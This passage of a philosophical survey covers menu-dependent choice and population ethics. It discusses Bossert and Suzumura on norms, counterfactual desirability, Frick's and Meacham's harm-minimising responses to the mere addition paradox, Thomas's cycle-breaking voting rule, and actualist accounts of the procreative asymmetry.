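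The method is more useful when we know the norm without having to infer it from the choices. A person reveals that x is at least as good as y if she may choose x from a menu on which the norm allows y. Bossert and Suzumura show that, when the norm is known, consistency requires that she be free to choose x from any menu where the norm allows x and she has revealed x to be at least as good as everything else the norm allows there.

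Suppose the only norm at dinner is to leave the last mango. Offered an orange and a pear, a guest will take only the orange. When there is also an apple, she will take only the pear. Her choice from the larger basket reveals that the pear is at least as good as the orange, so she should also be willing to take the pear from the smaller basket. She is not, and the norm cannot justify this because neither basket contains a mango.

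This only works if the norm describes the guests' manners correctly. Nick Baigent and Wulf Gaertner modelled politeness as taking one's second favourite when one has a single favourite. Bossert and Suzumura object that when there is one apple and one orange, a guest who prefers apples has no reason to take the orange out of politeness, because everyone else might prefer oranges.

### What could have been

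Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, argue that if we add properties such as fairness to the description of an outcome, we also need to explain why the outcome has them. In their main example, adapted from the economist Peter Diamond, a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who have equal claims to it. Many people would rather toss a coin than simply give the kidney to either patient. If a is the value of Ann getting the kidney and b is the value of Bob getting it, the expected value of the toss is ½a + ½b. That cannot be greater than both a and b, so in standard expected utility theory the toss cannot be better than both alternatives.

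One could say that Bob getting the kidney fairly is a better outcome than Bob just getting it. Bradley and Stefánsson want to know what makes it fair, and answer that Ann would have got the kidney if the coin had landed the other way. So instead of ranking only what actually happens, they rank it together with what would have happened if things had been different. Suppose we give these combinations the following values:

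| What happens | What would have happened if the coin had landed the other way | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Bob gets the kidney | Ann gets it | 10 |
| Ann gets the kidney | Bob gets it | 10 |
| Bob gets the kidney | Bob gets it | 8 |
| Ann gets the kidney | Ann gets it | 8 |

The coin toss leads to one of the top two rows, so its expected value is 10. Giving the kidney to either patient without a toss has a value of 8.

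The economist Paul Samuelson thought that what would happen if a coin landed heads should not affect how we value what happens if it lands tails, because only one of them can come about. Bradley and Stefánsson call the general assumption that only what actually happens matters "ethical actualism", which differs from the two other kinds of actualism in this debate. The kidney case is a good reason to doubt ethical actualism. It also weakens the argument that an option nobody takes cannot affect the value of the one taken.

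The same method applies to choices. Staying at home when one would otherwise have gone to Rome can differ in value from staying at home when one would otherwise have gone mountaineering. A menu is, in effect, a list of what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. The method therefore systematically includes the menu in what a person ranks, and it treats fairness, regret and cowardice alike. Stefánsson (2016) also argues in *Desirability of Conditionals* that we cannot reduce the value of what would have happened to the value of factual propositions.

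Caring about what could have been does not always change what a person chooses. Someone might want Bob to get the kidney, and also be a little happier whenever he would have got it if the coin had landed differently. If these two concerns are independent, she will rank giving it to Bob outright first, tossing a coin second, and giving it to Ann outright last. An ordinary expected utility calculation can produce this ranking. For her to prefer the toss to both alternatives, how much she values what could have happened has to depend on what does happen.

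Bradley and Stefánsson argue that their theory still constrains preferences, because the ranking of these combinations must satisfy the axioms of Richard Jeffrey's decision theory. For example, the value of something that could turn out in several ways must lie between the values of its best and worst results. Someone who valued the coin toss at 12 and each of its fully described results at 10 would break this rule. Herb, however, is not tossing a coin, and he could give his four outcomes the values 4, 3, 2 and 1 without breaking any of the axioms. Bradley and Stefánsson say their explanation is only partial, and leave it to moral philosophy and psychology to explain why what could have been should matter, or why people care about it.

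### Writing morality into the options

The factory case raises a further difficulty because the new option makes an old one wrong. One could save α by treating "opening a low-standards factory permissibly" and "opening a low-standards factory wrongly" as different options. Rulli and Worsnip argue that α would then lose its main use in decision theory, which is to let us explain choices from different menus with the same preferences.

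It can be hard to say what makes it true that someone prefers one option to another when she is going to choose a third. A natural answer is that she would choose the first if she had only those two. But if opening the low-standards factory is wrong only when she could open a high-standards one, she can never face a choice between just "opening no factory" and "opening a low-standards factory wrongly". Her preference between those two, like Maurice's, would have to be one that no choice could reveal.

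Rulli and Worsnip also object that this description depends on a controversial view of moral motivation. It implies that the owner cares about whether her act is wrong as such, when she may simply care about her workers. It also makes it hard to compare the preferences of people who disagree about morality. Suppose her business partner thinks the low-standards factory is permissible even when they could open a better one. If they disagreed about whether a vase was a genuine Ming, we could ask each what they would want if it were. But the owner does not think the low-standards factory could be permissible when the better one is available, so we cannot ask her what she would want if it were. And if we say that both partners just want to do what is permissible, then both get what they want whenever they do the right thing, even if one of them strongly objects to it.

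One reply is to describe the option by the facts that make the act wrong rather than by its wrongness. The option would then be "opening a low-standards factory when one could have opened a better one". This avoids the problems about motivation and disagreement and fits Neumann's rule. But it puts the menu back into the option, so the option can no longer appear on both menus, and α does not apply to it.

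Another reply is that we can carry moral comparisons from one decision to another without α. Muñoz's reasons and prerogatives were the same on every menu, and they explained what the rescuer was permitted to do on each. If a similar account works for the factory, we can predict what the owner may do from facts that stay the same across menus, even if her actual choices violate α. Rulli and Worsnip's argument would still count against describing the options by their moral status, but it would not follow that each menu needs its own ranking.

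### Choosing fruit and choosing worlds

On the possible-worlds account, people choose between complete worlds and have preferences over them, so the description of an option leaves out nothing they care about. This might suit a philosopher who wants to know whether a particular choice was rational given everything the agent cared about. It is much less useful to an economist who wants to predict what people will buy this year from what they bought last year, because on this account nobody faces the same option twice.

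An alternative is to distinguish what people choose from what they have preferences about. The guest chooses a piece of fruit but has preferences about the outcome of taking it, so her choices of fruit can violate α even though her ranking of outcomes is fixed. On this approach, a violation is a sign that something about the menu matters to her, and we can look for it without assuming she is irrational.

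Filipović would leave the menu out of the outcomes. On his view, an outcome may include a piece of history only if the agent could have ended up with that outcome whatever else was on offer. For example, getting $100 by theft can be a different outcome from getting it as a gift, but staying at home after turning down mountaineering is the same outcome as staying at home after turning down Rome. Maurice's preferences are then intransitive. Filipović thinks they may still be rational, because rationality might require transitivity only in some kinds of decision. For instance, if Maurice finds all three holidays acceptable, he could take the first one he is offered instead of looking for the best.

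This makes violations easy to identify, but we still need to know when they are irrational. Herb could also buy the first shares he finds acceptable. To criticise him and not Maurice, Filipović would have to explain why transitivity applies to Herb's investments but not to Maurice's holidays. Filipović says more work is needed on which rules suit which situations. Until someone does it, his view has the same gap as Broome's, which needs an account of what counts as a justifier.

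### What menu-dependence can mean for complete worlds

The argument that no complete world can appear on two menus applied to one person choosing at one moment. But a world includes a whole history, in which a person makes many choices. Suppose a woman could bring about any of twelve worlds this morning, and by this afternoon her own choices have ruled out all but three. Those three worlds were on both menus, and the history of each includes both menus. So α is not vacuous when we compare menus at different times. It requires that if she may choose a world this morning and it is still available this afternoon, she may choose it then too. If her ranking of the remaining worlds changes just because she has ruled out the others, her preferences over complete worlds are menu-dependent, and redescribing the worlds cannot remove that dependence.

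Goodness could also depend on a comparison set that is not anyone's menu. Handfield's relation, on which x is better than y given a set q, makes sense even if nobody could choose from q. A complete world includes what the people in it could have done, but not the other worlds we compare it with. Someone could therefore hold that x is better than y when we consider only the two of them, but worse when we also consider z. But the cases of the guest, the rescuer and the officials do not support this view, because what mattered in each was what the agent could have done, which is already part of the world.

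Even when we can redescribe a reversal as a fixed ranking of worlds, doing so can change what follows from it. A single ranking has to compare worlds with different menus, whereas someone who uses a separate ranking for each menu can leave those comparisons open. The difference matters for the rule that makes the largest individual shortfall as small as possible. Suppose Ann gets 3 and Beth gets 5, and the only alternative was 8 for Ann and 2 for Beth. The largest shortfall is Ann's, which is 5. If 0 for Ann and 12 for Beth had also been available, Beth's shortfall would have been 7. So if smaller shortfalls make a world better, destroying that third option before anyone could choose it would be an improvement, even though Ann would still get 3 and Beth 5. That is hard to accept as a claim about how good the worlds are, but someone who uses the rule only to choose from each menu does not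 have to accept it.

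## Comparing worlds that contain different people

Ann and Beth exist in every world the officials can bring about, so it always makes sense to ask how much each would gain or lose. But many choices affect who will ever exist, from a couple's decision about having a child to a country's choice of energy policy. Some worlds then contain people who don't exist in others, and seemingly obvious judgments about pairs of worlds may no longer fit into one ranking. Several philosophers have responded by proposing that what is acceptable depends on which options are available.

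### The mere addition paradox

Derek Parfit described the best-known case in 1984. Suppose a number measures how well a person's whole life goes, with lives above zero worth living and lives below zero not. The worlds are these:

| World | Original ten people | Ten additional people | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 each | do not exist | 1,000 | 100 |
| A+ | 100 each | 1 each | 1,010 | 50.5 |
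| E | 51 each | 51 each | 1,020 | 51 |

A+ does not seem worse than A, because the original people are just as well off and the additional people have lives that are worth living, if only barely. E seems better than A+, because it has the same people, higher total and average well-being, and no inequality. Yet many people think that E, where lives are about half as good as those in A, is worse than A.

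These judgments cannot all hold in one complete and transitive ranking. If A+ is not worse than A, it is at least as good, and since E is better than A+, E must be better than A. The same steps apply to E. Adding twenty people at 1 and sharing the welfare out with a small gain gives forty people at 26.5. Each round doubles the population and leaves everyone with half the previous welfare plus 1. After ten rounds there are 10,240 people with about 2.1 each, and this world must rank above A. Parfit called this kind of result the repugnant conclusion, which says that for any population with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better.

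Giving up completeness helps a little. Many people think that adding a person with a good life is neutral, but John Broome argued that neutral cannot mean "equally good". If a world with a child at welfare level 5 and a world with the same child at level 10 were each as good as a world without her, they would be equally good, even though the second is better. One could say instead that the world without her is incomparable with both. This violates β, as the lake case did, but Stewart points out that it satisfies path independence, because "better than" is still transitive.

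A might be incomparable with both A+ and E. Neither A nor E is then better than the other, so one may choose E, and after enough rounds one may choose the 10,240 drab lives. People who find the repugnant conclusion repugnant usually object to that too. But if A is better than E and E is better than A+, then by transitivity A is better than A+, even though A+ only adds people who are glad to be alive.

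### Frick's proposal

Johann Frick wants to keep all three judgments. As Stewart reports his view, A+ is acceptable beside A alone, but it becomes unjust once E is also available, and A is then the only acceptable choice:

C({A, A+}) = {A, A+}

C({A+, E}) = {E}

C({A, E}) = {A}

C({A, A+, E}) = {A}

Nobody can give the additional ten more than 1 when A and A+ are the only options, but the original ten could share with them when E is available. Ordinary views about parenthood are similar. Few people blame a poor couple for having a child who will have few comforts, as long as the child's life is good on the whole. But if a rich couple plan to have a child and leave it just as poor so they can spend the money on themselves, they seem to wrong the child, though they would wrong nobody by staying childless.

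The additional ten people also exist in E, where they have 51, so their lives at 1 can be compared with their lives in E as well as with non-existence. If A were the only alternative, one could fairly object that a life at 1 cannot be unfair to someone who would otherwise never have existed.

Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006), in *Person-Affecting Paretian Egalitarianism with Variable Population Size*, give principles that support much of Frick's pattern. They treat justice as a matter of wronging nobody, and assume that a world does not wrong people who do not exist in it or people for whom no available world is better. On the full menu, A therefore wrongs nobody, because the original ten fare best there and the others do not exist. A+ also wrongs nobody when A is the only alternative, despite the gap between 100 and 1. Once E is available, the additional ten could have had more, so the principles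 no longer imply that A+ wrongs nobody. Tungodden and Vallentyne describe justice by a choice function instead of a ranking, and they doubt that it has to satisfy α.

Frick also claims that the injustice of A+ makes it a worse outcome, other things being equal, than it is when only A is available. Larry Temkin defended the related idea that how much an inequality matters can depend on what it is compared with. Weber (2007) argues in *Is equality essentially comparative?* that we should reject Temkin's view, and with it his use of the mere addition paradox to argue against transitivity. If the gap between 100 and 1 is equally bad whether or not E is available, someone who accepts A+ when the only alternative is A has to say that the extra lives make up for the gap, and then needs a different reason for refusing A+ when E is available.

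The claim about value is also implausible from a bystander's point of view. Suppose a historian studies a society like A+ and discovers that its rulers could have brought about E. She may condemn the rulers and wish they had chosen E. But it would be strange if the discovery gave her a reason to wish that the poorer half had never been born, since their lives were worth living and their absence would have helped nobody. The woman watching the rescue from the far bank of the lake was in the same position. Frick could be right about what the rulers may choose even if the discovery doesn't change how good A and A+ are.

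### Path independence and a single relation

Frick's permissions conflict with path independence, which lets an agent shortlist from parts of a menu in any order. Stewart proves that if a path-independent choice function permits A+ from {A, A+} and only E from {A+, E}, it must also permit E from {A, E}.

To see why, suppose that only A is permissible from {A, E}. If we shortlist from {A+, E} first, only E survives, and the final choice from {A, E} leaves only A. If we shortlist from {A, E} first, only A survives, and the final choice is between A and A+, where A+ is permissible. A+ is then permissible on the full menu of three worlds by the second route but not by the first, which violates path independence. So E must be permissible from {A, E}. If the additional population is large enough and its lives are drab enough, E is a world of lives barely worth living, and the repugnant conclusion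 follows in a single step.

Stewart takes this as a reason to doubt the ethical judgments. But a defender of Frick can reply in the same way as the polite guest. A+ is unjust because E is available, and E is still available while the chooser is thinking only about A and A+. Frick says something similar about options that a person knows she will be offered later.

The proof also works if path independence is replaced by the weaker assumption that strict preferences between pairs are transitive. Under this assumption, someone who must choose A over E, and E over A+, must also choose A over A+. Frick's pattern violates this, which raises the question of whether the pattern requires a ranking that changes with the menu or only a fixed relation that is not transitive.

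A single fixed relation can generate all four lines. The permissions satisfy α, because A is the only world permitted from the full menu and is also permitted from both pairs that contain it. They satisfy γ, because A is the only world permitted from two different pairs and is also permitted from their union. They violate only β, because A and A+ are both permitted from the smaller menu but only A is permitted from the larger one. By the first classical theorem, such a relation must exist, and Stewart identifies it in a footnote. A is better than E, E is better than A+, and neither A nor A+ is better than the other. A+ is impermissible on the full menu only because that menu includes E, which is better than A+ whatever the menu.

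This relation is acyclic, meaning that no chain of worlds, each better than the next, leads back to where it started. Every finite menu therefore contains at least one world with no better alternative in that menu.

One can extend the relation from these three worlds to any number of worlds. If X and Y have equally many people, X is better than Y if it has the higher total welfare. If X has fewer people than Y, X is better if it has the higher average welfare, unless Y is just X with extra people added. In all other cases, neither is better. The first rule puts E above A+, and the second puts A above E. The exception applies to A and A+, so neither of them is better. There can be no cycle, because a better world never has more people than a worse one. The worlds in a cycle would therefore all have the same number of people, and each would need a higher total than the next, which is impossible.

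This rule is more convincing as a proof that a fixed relation can produce Frick's pattern than as a theory of what is good. Suppose one person has a welfare of 97, and we have to add either three people at 1 or one person at −1. Adding the person at −1 gives a smaller population with an average welfare of 48 instead of 25, so the rule ranks that world higher. Comparing the worst-off person in each world instead of the averages avoids this result and still produces Frick's pattern.

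The rule still has a problem after that repair. Suppose that the original ten have 101 in A+ instead of 100. A+ is then no longer A with extra people added, since nobody in it has exactly 100, so the rule ranks A above A+. Making the original ten better off has thus turned A+ from acceptable to unacceptable. One could widen the exception so that neither world is better, but this seems too weak, because if the original ten gain and the others have lives worth living, A+ seems better than A when those are the only two options.

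### The harm-minimising view

Some views of population do break α. Meacham, in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, develops one called the harm-minimising view. A person's peak is the highest welfare she has in any available world, counting her welfare as 0 wherever she does not exist. Her harm in a world is the amount by which she falls short of her peak there. The total harm in a world w includes only the people who exist in it:

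harm(w) = sum, over everyone i who exists in w, of (peak of i − welfare of i in w)

A world is permissible if no other available world contains less harm. When A, A+ and E are all available, the original ten people have a peak of 100 and the others have a peak of 51. A contains no harm, A+ contains 500 and E contains 490, so only A is permissible. The view also gives the verdicts Frick wants when only two of the worlds are available, so in this case it violates only β.

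The following worlds have a similar structure, but Ann gains a little when Ben is added:

| World | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 10 | does not exist |
| w₂ | 11 | 1 |
| w₃ | 5 | 5 |

The view gives these results for every menu with more than one world:

| Menu | Ann's peak | Ben's peak | Harm in w₁ | Harm in w₂ | Harm in w₃ | Permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁, w₂ | 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 | | w₂ |
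| w₁, w₃ | 10 | 5 | 0 | | 5 | w₁ |
| w₂, w₃ | 11 | 5 | | 4 | 6 | w₂ |
| w₁, w₂, w₃ | 11 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 6 | w₁ |

w₂ beats each of the others in a pair, but w₁ wins when all three are available. This violates α, because w₁ is permissible on the full menu and impermissible beside w₂ alone. It also violates γ, because w₂ is permissible in both of its pairs but not in their union. The pairs themselves fit one flawless ranking, with w₂ first, w₁ second and w₃ last. Like Schenone's shopper, the view departs from that ranking only when there is a third option.

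Each person here corresponds to a state in a regret rule, such as a dry or wet year. Ann's peak corresponds to the best available harvest in a dry year, Ben's to the best in a wet year, and their harms to regrets. Once the farmer averaged her regrets, her ranking of the crops no longer depended on the menu. The harm-minimising view adds up harms, so one might expect its ranking not to depend on the menu either.

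It isn't, because it leaves Ben out of the sum for w₁. Adding w₃ to the first menu raises Ben's peak from 1 to 5. That adds 4 to the harm in w₂, where he exists, but nothing to the harm in w₁, where he doesn't. This is like the farmer counting her regrets in wet years for some crops but not others. If Ben's absence from w₁ counted as a shortfall of 5, the three harms would be 6, 4 and 6, and the view would choose w₂. If it always counted absences this way, it would choose the world with the highest total welfare whatever else was on the menu, as it already does when the same people exist in every world.

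Meacham does not count harm to people who do not exist. Meacham does this to capture the procreative asymmetry, the common belief that we have reason not to create people whose lives would be miserable, but no corresponding reason to create people whose lives would be good. A miserable person has a peak of 0 if she could have gone uncreated, so creating her adds harm, while failing to create a happy person adds none.

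Critics think this treatment is arbitrary. The forum post *Against Conditional Beneficence* objects that Frick builds in the asymmetry by considering only reasons to oppose worlds, based on how badly people fare in them, and never reasons to favour worlds because people flourish in them. If someone's suffering can count against a world that never comes about, it seems her happiness could count in its favour. One reply is that some reasons concern only how to treat people if they exist. Someone who makes a promise should keep it, but she has no reason to make more promises just to keep them. This analogy makes the asymmetry intelligible, but it doesn't prove that our reasons to benefit people work like our reasons to keep promises.

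Even if we accept the asymmetry, the choice of w₁ from the full menu is hard to defend. Ben's complaint about w₂ is that he could have had 5. But the only way to give him 5 is to take 6 from Ann, and on this view, we should not do that when the choice is between w₂ and w₃. So Ben is complaining about missing something that the view implies he should not have received.

Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, uses a more extreme case from Jacob Ross. Adam can live alone with a welfare of 10, he and Eve can both have 20, or he can have −200 while she has 100. The harms are 10, 80 and 220 respectively, so the view requires that Adam live alone. Both people would have good lives in the second world, and the view prefers it to either of the others when only two worlds are available. It loses when all three are available because Eve could have had 100 in the third world,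 where Adam's life is terrible.

Otsuka's restriction to genuine moral options might exclude the third world from Ross's menu, in which case the second world would rank first. But the restriction would not obviously exclude w₃, where both people have decent lives.

Meacham's main defence of menu-dependence is that it is a strength. He proves that anyone who accepts the three judgments about A, A+ and E, and always permits at least one option, must violate an independence condition. He also mentions the reply that worlds include their menus, but does not rely on it.

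However, as Stewart notes, the condition is equivalent to α and β together, and Frick's pattern shows that violating β is enough to violate the condition. So the proof supports the harm-minimising view's verdicts on A, A+ and E, but not its verdict on w₁, w₂ and w₃, where an ordinary ranking fits every pair.

### Creating nobody, or creating someone else

Another difficulty, which Meacham credits to James Patten, arises when there are two ways of creating the same people. Suppose a couple can have no children, two children with welfares of 5 and 10, or the same two children with welfares of 6 and 9. Whichever way they have the children, one child has 1 less welfare than it could have had. The view counts this as a harm and so requires the couple to stay childless. If only one of the two ways were available, the view would permit them to have the children.

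Meacham suspects that this seems wrong only because we tacitly assume that the menu cannot matter. He compares a case in which the couple can have no children, a pair with 5 and 10, or a pair with 10 and 20. Most people agree that the couple may have no children or the better-off pair, but may not have the pair with 5 and 10, though they could have chosen that pair if the only alternative were to have no children.

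In the second case, 5 and 10 is wrong because something better is available. A fixed relation between pairs gives the same verdict, which breaks only β. In Patten's case every pair is a tie, so a fixed relation would permit all three options. The view permits only one, which breaks γ. We can therefore accept the verdict in the second case without accepting the one in Patten's.

Patten's problem extends beyond small families. Almost any policy will leave some future people worse off than they would have been under another policy, and the only sure way to avoid harming them is not to create them. The view can therefore count against creating new people even when all of them would have excellent lives.

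If some of the new lives would be bad, the opposition is stronger still. One of Thomas's cases is a choice between creating nobody and creating three people with welfares of 10, 10 and −1. Only the third person's harm counts, so the view requires creating nobody. Applied to humanity as a whole, this seems to favour extinction. Meacham replies that our intuitions about extinction also reflect other things, such as the value of the species and the wishes of people alive now. He imagines a deity deciding whether to add two people to a flourishing universe, one very happy and one whose life falls just short of being worth living. In this case, he does not find it counterintuitive that the deity should decline.

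Thomas prefers to let additional good lives offset additional bad ones without outweighing them. The two people at 10 can then make creating the third permissible, but never obligatory. He is unsure whether additional good lives can also offset losses to people who exist anyway. He calls a view "soft" if it allows this and "hard" if it does not.

Another problem arises when two worlds contain different people. Parfit imagined a 14-year-old girl who could have a child now or wait and have a different child later. The first child would have a hard life, and the second a much better one. Suppose the first would have a wellbeing of 5 and the second 10. Neither child would be worse off than they could have been, so if only harms to particular people count, there is nothing wrong with having the first.

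Meacham matches as many people as possible in one world with people in the other, and treats each matched pair as one person for moral purposes. The girl's first child then counts as falling 5 short. Matching also helps with the repugnant conclusion when the two populations have no members in common. Suppose one world has ten people at 100 and the other has a vast number of different people at 1. Without matching, neither world contains any harm, so both are permissible. If we match them, ten people in the larger world count as having lost 99 each, for a total harm of 990, so only the smaller world is permissible.

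Thomas is not sure that we should always treat different people as if they were the same. He cites David Boonin's case in which we can create either a horse with the modest welfare of a good horse's life or a human being with much higher welfare. Creating the horse doesn't seem wrong, but it would count as harming someone if we treated the horse and the human as the same individual.

### Choosing when the comparisons form a cycle

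The earlier change to A+, which gave the original ten a small benefit, makes trouble for α as well. Suppose the worlds are now these:

| World | Original ten people | Ten additional people |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 each | do not exist |
| A+ | 101 each | 1 each |
| E | 52 each | 52 each |

It seems that one ought to choose A+ over A, because the original people gain and the others have lives worth living. One ought to choose E over A+ for the same reasons as before. If one also ought to choose A over E, the comparisons form a full cycle. Any choice from all three worlds then violates α, because for each world there is another that one ought to choose over it when only those two are available. Unlike in the case of w₁, w₂ and w₃, one can keep α here only by giving up one of the judgments about pairs.

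Thomas accepts that "ought to choose over" is not transitive, and adapts a voting rule by Markus Schulze to select from menus of worlds. The rule uses the strength of the reasons for choosing one world over the other in each pair. A chain is a series of worlds in which we ought to choose each world over the one before it, and it is as strong as its weakest step. World A beats world B if the strongest chain from B to A is stronger than any chain from A to B. A world is permissible if no world on the menu beats it.

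On a hard view, creating good lives provides no reason for or against a world, so the strength of the reasons depends only on the people who exist in both worlds. The reasons for A+ over A have a strength of 10, because ten people gain 1 each. The reasons for E over A+ have a strength of 20, because total welfare is 20 higher in E. The reasons for A over E have a strength of 480, because ten people are each worse off by 48 in E.

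The chain from E to A has a strength of 480, and the chain back through A+ has a strength of 10, so A beats E. The chain from A+ to A through E has a strength of 20, and the direct step back has a strength of 10, so A also beats A+. Only A is therefore permissible. The weakest judgment in the cycle is that one ought to choose A+ over A, and the rule effectively overrides it only when E is available.

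The rule never rejects a world that beats every other world in pairwise comparison. It therefore selects w₂ from w₁, w₂ and w₃, and in Ross's case it selects the world where Adam and Eve both have 20.

Strengths matter because a rule without them might permit everything in a cycle. Suppose we add a world A−, in which the original ten have 99 each and nobody else exists. One ought to choose A+ over A−, E over A+ and A− over E, so A− is in a cycle too. Some rules in the literature would therefore permit A−, even though the same ten people exist in A and are all better off there. On Thomas's rule, A− is impermissible because the strongest chain from A− to A has a strength of 20, while the strongest chain from A to A− has a strength of 10.

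He also rejects a rule that adds up the reasons for and against each option. If three options form an evenly balanced cycle, that rule sensibly permits all of them. But if we add a copy of one option, identical except that the agent twitches her nose, the rule counts the reasons involving that option twice and requires one of the other two.

Thomas's own rule works only if the strengths of all the reasons are comparable, a limitation he acknowledges. It can also bring back the repugnant conclusion. Suppose ten people have 100 each in A. In a new version of A+, they have 201 each, and there are also 990 people with 1 each. In Z, all 1,000 people have 4 each. On the hard view, the reasons for A+ over A have a strength of 1,010, those for Z over A+ have 1,000, and those for A over Z have 960. The preference for A over Z is now the weakest link, so only Z is permissible. Without A+, one would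 have to choose A, so adding an option that is itself impermissible makes it obligatory to choose a thousand drab lives over ten excellent ones.

A soft view reaches similar results more easily. In the version where everyone in E has 52, the additional people in E have a total welfare of 520, which fully offsets the loss of 480 to the original ten. One may then choose either A or E when those are the only options. There is no longer a cycle, because A is not preferred to E. When A+ is also available, only E is permissible.

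Even where Thomas's rule violates α, the comparison between any two worlds is the same on every menu. The reasons to choose A+ over A have a strength of 10 whether or not E is available, and only the permissions change. Thomas also doubts that these permissions are facts about which worlds are better. He suggests that a leading theory of the value of outcomes ranks them by total welfare, and that some considerations make a world better without requiring anyone to bring it about. On that theory, E is better than A whatever else is on the menu, even when the hard view forbids choosing E.

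## Whether only actual people's interests count

The harm-minimising view counts Ben's shortfall in the worlds where he exists, but not his absence from the others. A natural defence is that someone who never exists has no interests to neglect. Bax (2023), in *What is Moral Actualism?*, imagines that Kalani takes a job in New York and puts off having a child. Her neighbour complains that this was bad for the baby she would have had if she had stayed. Kalani can reply that this baby will never exist, so her move was not bad for anyone.

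Actualism about people turns this reply into the principle that the only interests that count are those of people who exist at some time, past, present or future. Possibilism about people also counts the interests of those who could have existed. But who exists often depends on the choice we are judging, so an actualist has to say which people's interests count. The philosopher Caspar Hare discussed a strong and a weak version of actualism in his 2007 paper *Voices From Another World*. Necessitarianism is related to both versions but is more restrictive.

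| View | Whose interests count when we judge an option |
|---|---|
| Strong actualism | Everyone who in fact exists, given what the agent in fact chooses |
| Weak actualism | Everyone who would exist if the agent chose that option |
| Necessitarianism | Everyone who exists in every available world |
| Possibilism about people | Everyone who exists in at least one available world |

To compare these views, suppose each adds up the welfare of the people it counts and scores a person's absence as 0. Possibilism then ranks worlds by total welfare, and that ranking is the same on every menu.

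### Joy and Misery

Actualism is attractive mainly because it might explain the procreative asymmetry. Spencer states the asymmetry as two claims: if we don't create Joy, we do nothing wrong, and if we don't create Misery, another person, whose life would be miserable, we do what we are obliged to do. According to *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry*, philosophers have worried that these claims are inconsistent, and actualism shows why most clearly. If we create nobody, Joy and Misery are both merely possible people, and it is hard to see how Misery's suffering could count when Joy's happiness does not.

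To work out what actualists should say, Spencer gives each option a separate value for each choice the agent might actually make. Suppose Joy's life would be worth 10 to her. Each row of the table covers a different actual choice, and only the people who exist given that choice contribute to that row's values.

| If we in fact | Value of creating Joy | Value of creating nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Create Joy | 10 | 0 |
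| Create nobody | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the bottom row mean that nobody who exists gains or loses either way. If Misery's life would be worth −10 to her, the values in her case are:

| If we in fact | Value of creating Misery | Value of creating nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Create Misery | −10 | 0 |
| Create nobody | 0 | 0 |

The tables assume that a life can be better or worse for someone than never existing, which some philosophers deny. They argue that if non-existence were better for Misery than her life, it would still have been better for her if she had never existed, and nothing can be better for someone who does not exist. Spencer rejects the step from "is better" to "would still have been better". A person can prefer never to have been born, even though she would have no preferences if she hadn't been born.

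A strong actualist finds the row for what we in fact do and permits whatever has the highest value in it. If we create Joy, creating her was obligatory. If we create nobody, both options were permissible. So we can never violate an obligation to create Joy, because we have one only if we create her. The method gives a bad result for Misery. If we create nobody, both options have a value of 0, so it would have been permissible to create Misery.

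Both cases involve normative variance, since whether an act is permissible depends on whether we do it. Creating nobody instead of Joy is permissible only if we do it, which Spencer calls attractive permission, while creating Misery is permissible only if we don't, which he calls elusive permission.

A weak actualist judges each option by its own row. In the row for creating Misery, that option has a value of −10 and creating nobody has 0, so creating Misery is wrong whatever we do. Creating nobody is permissible in both cases, and so is creating Joy. Weak actualism therefore implies both halves of the asymmetry without normative variance.

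Spencer nevertheless thinks it is mistaken about Joy. He argues that once she exists, creating nobody would have been worse for her and better for no one, and therefore wrong. In support, he claims that we should be glad afterwards if we created Joy, but neither glad nor sorry if we created nobody. This is weak evidence, because people are often glad to have done things they were free not to do. A couple can be glad they had their daughter without thinking it would have been wrong to remain childless.

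### When every choice would be wrong

Hare's main objection to actualism comes from a case in which someone has to create a miserable person. As Bax retells it, Kate must create either Jack or Jane, and each would be relentlessly miserable and would prefer not to exist. If each life is worth −10 to the person living it, the values are:

| If Kate in fact | Value of creating Jack | Value of creating Jane |
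|---|---|---|
| Creates Jack | −10 | 0 |
| Creates Jane | 0 | −10 |

On strong actualism, if Kate creates Jack, she ought to have created Jane, and if she creates Jane, she ought to have created Jack. Hare finds it odd that she can know, before deciding, that she ought not to do whatever she is going to do. There is always a right option, but she would make it wrong by taking it, so its existence is little comfort, as Krister Bykvist (2007) points out about such cases in *Violations of Normative Invariance*.

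Weak actualism implies that Kate ought not to take either option. This conflicts with the principle that if one has only two options and ought not to take the first, one ought to take the second. Some philosophers already reject that principle because of tragic choices, such as when a mother is forced to decide which of her children will die. Spencer thinks Kate's choice of which of two equally miserable people to create is an even better candidate for a real dilemma, because it benefits no one, while the mother's choice at least benefits the child who lives.

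As Bax explains, following Hare, an actualist cannot say that both options are equally bad and that Kate may therefore take either. If Kate defends creating Jack by saying that creating Jane would have been just as bad for Jane, she appeals to the interests of someone who will never exist.

Bax proposes that actualists should count only people alive at the time of the choice. Neither Jack nor Jane counts, so Kate may create either one. But Misery does not count either, so no one's interests count against creating her when one could create nobody. Bax suggests that our concern for future generations can rest on general moral standards rather than duties owed to particular people. Those standards would then have to explain why creating Misery is wrong but failing to create Joy is not, which actualism was supposed to explain.

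### Permissions that survive being used

Spencer's own view, stable actualism, allows attractive permission but not elusive permission. An option stably maximises value if it has the highest value both in the row for what the agent actually does and in its own row. If any options meet this condition, they and only they are permissible. If we create nobody, creating Misery ties for the highest value in the bottom row of her table, but it has a lower value than creating nobody in the top row, which is its own, so it is impermissible. The verdicts about Joy are the same as on strong actualism.

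The rule assumes that whatever makes an act permissible must still be true if one does it. An elusive permission is one that lapses if one acts on it. Spencer finds the same pattern in beliefs. A man's record of honest dealing might be good evidence that he would make a good politician, but if he believed this, his belief would be strong evidence that he would not. He does not seem permitted to believe it, even though his evidence currently supports it.

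Nothing similar rules out options that are permissible only if chosen. In one of Spencer's examples, a woman is deciding whether to move to a town or a city. If she moves to the city, she will come to prefer it, but if she moves to the town, she will be indifferent between them. If she ought to satisfy the preferences she actually ends up with, moving to the town is permissible only if she moves there.

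John Broome finds it implausible that what someone ought to do could depend on what she does. Bykvist argues that such dependence is not paradoxical in itself, but he discusses a worry about how anyone could use a theory that allows it. To know whether an act is permissible, the agent would first have to know whether she is going to do it, and by then she has nothing left to deliberate about. Spencer replies that the agent can still use deliberation to narrow her options to those that would be permissible if chosen, and then pick one arbitrarily. This answers the worry as long as there is at least one such option.

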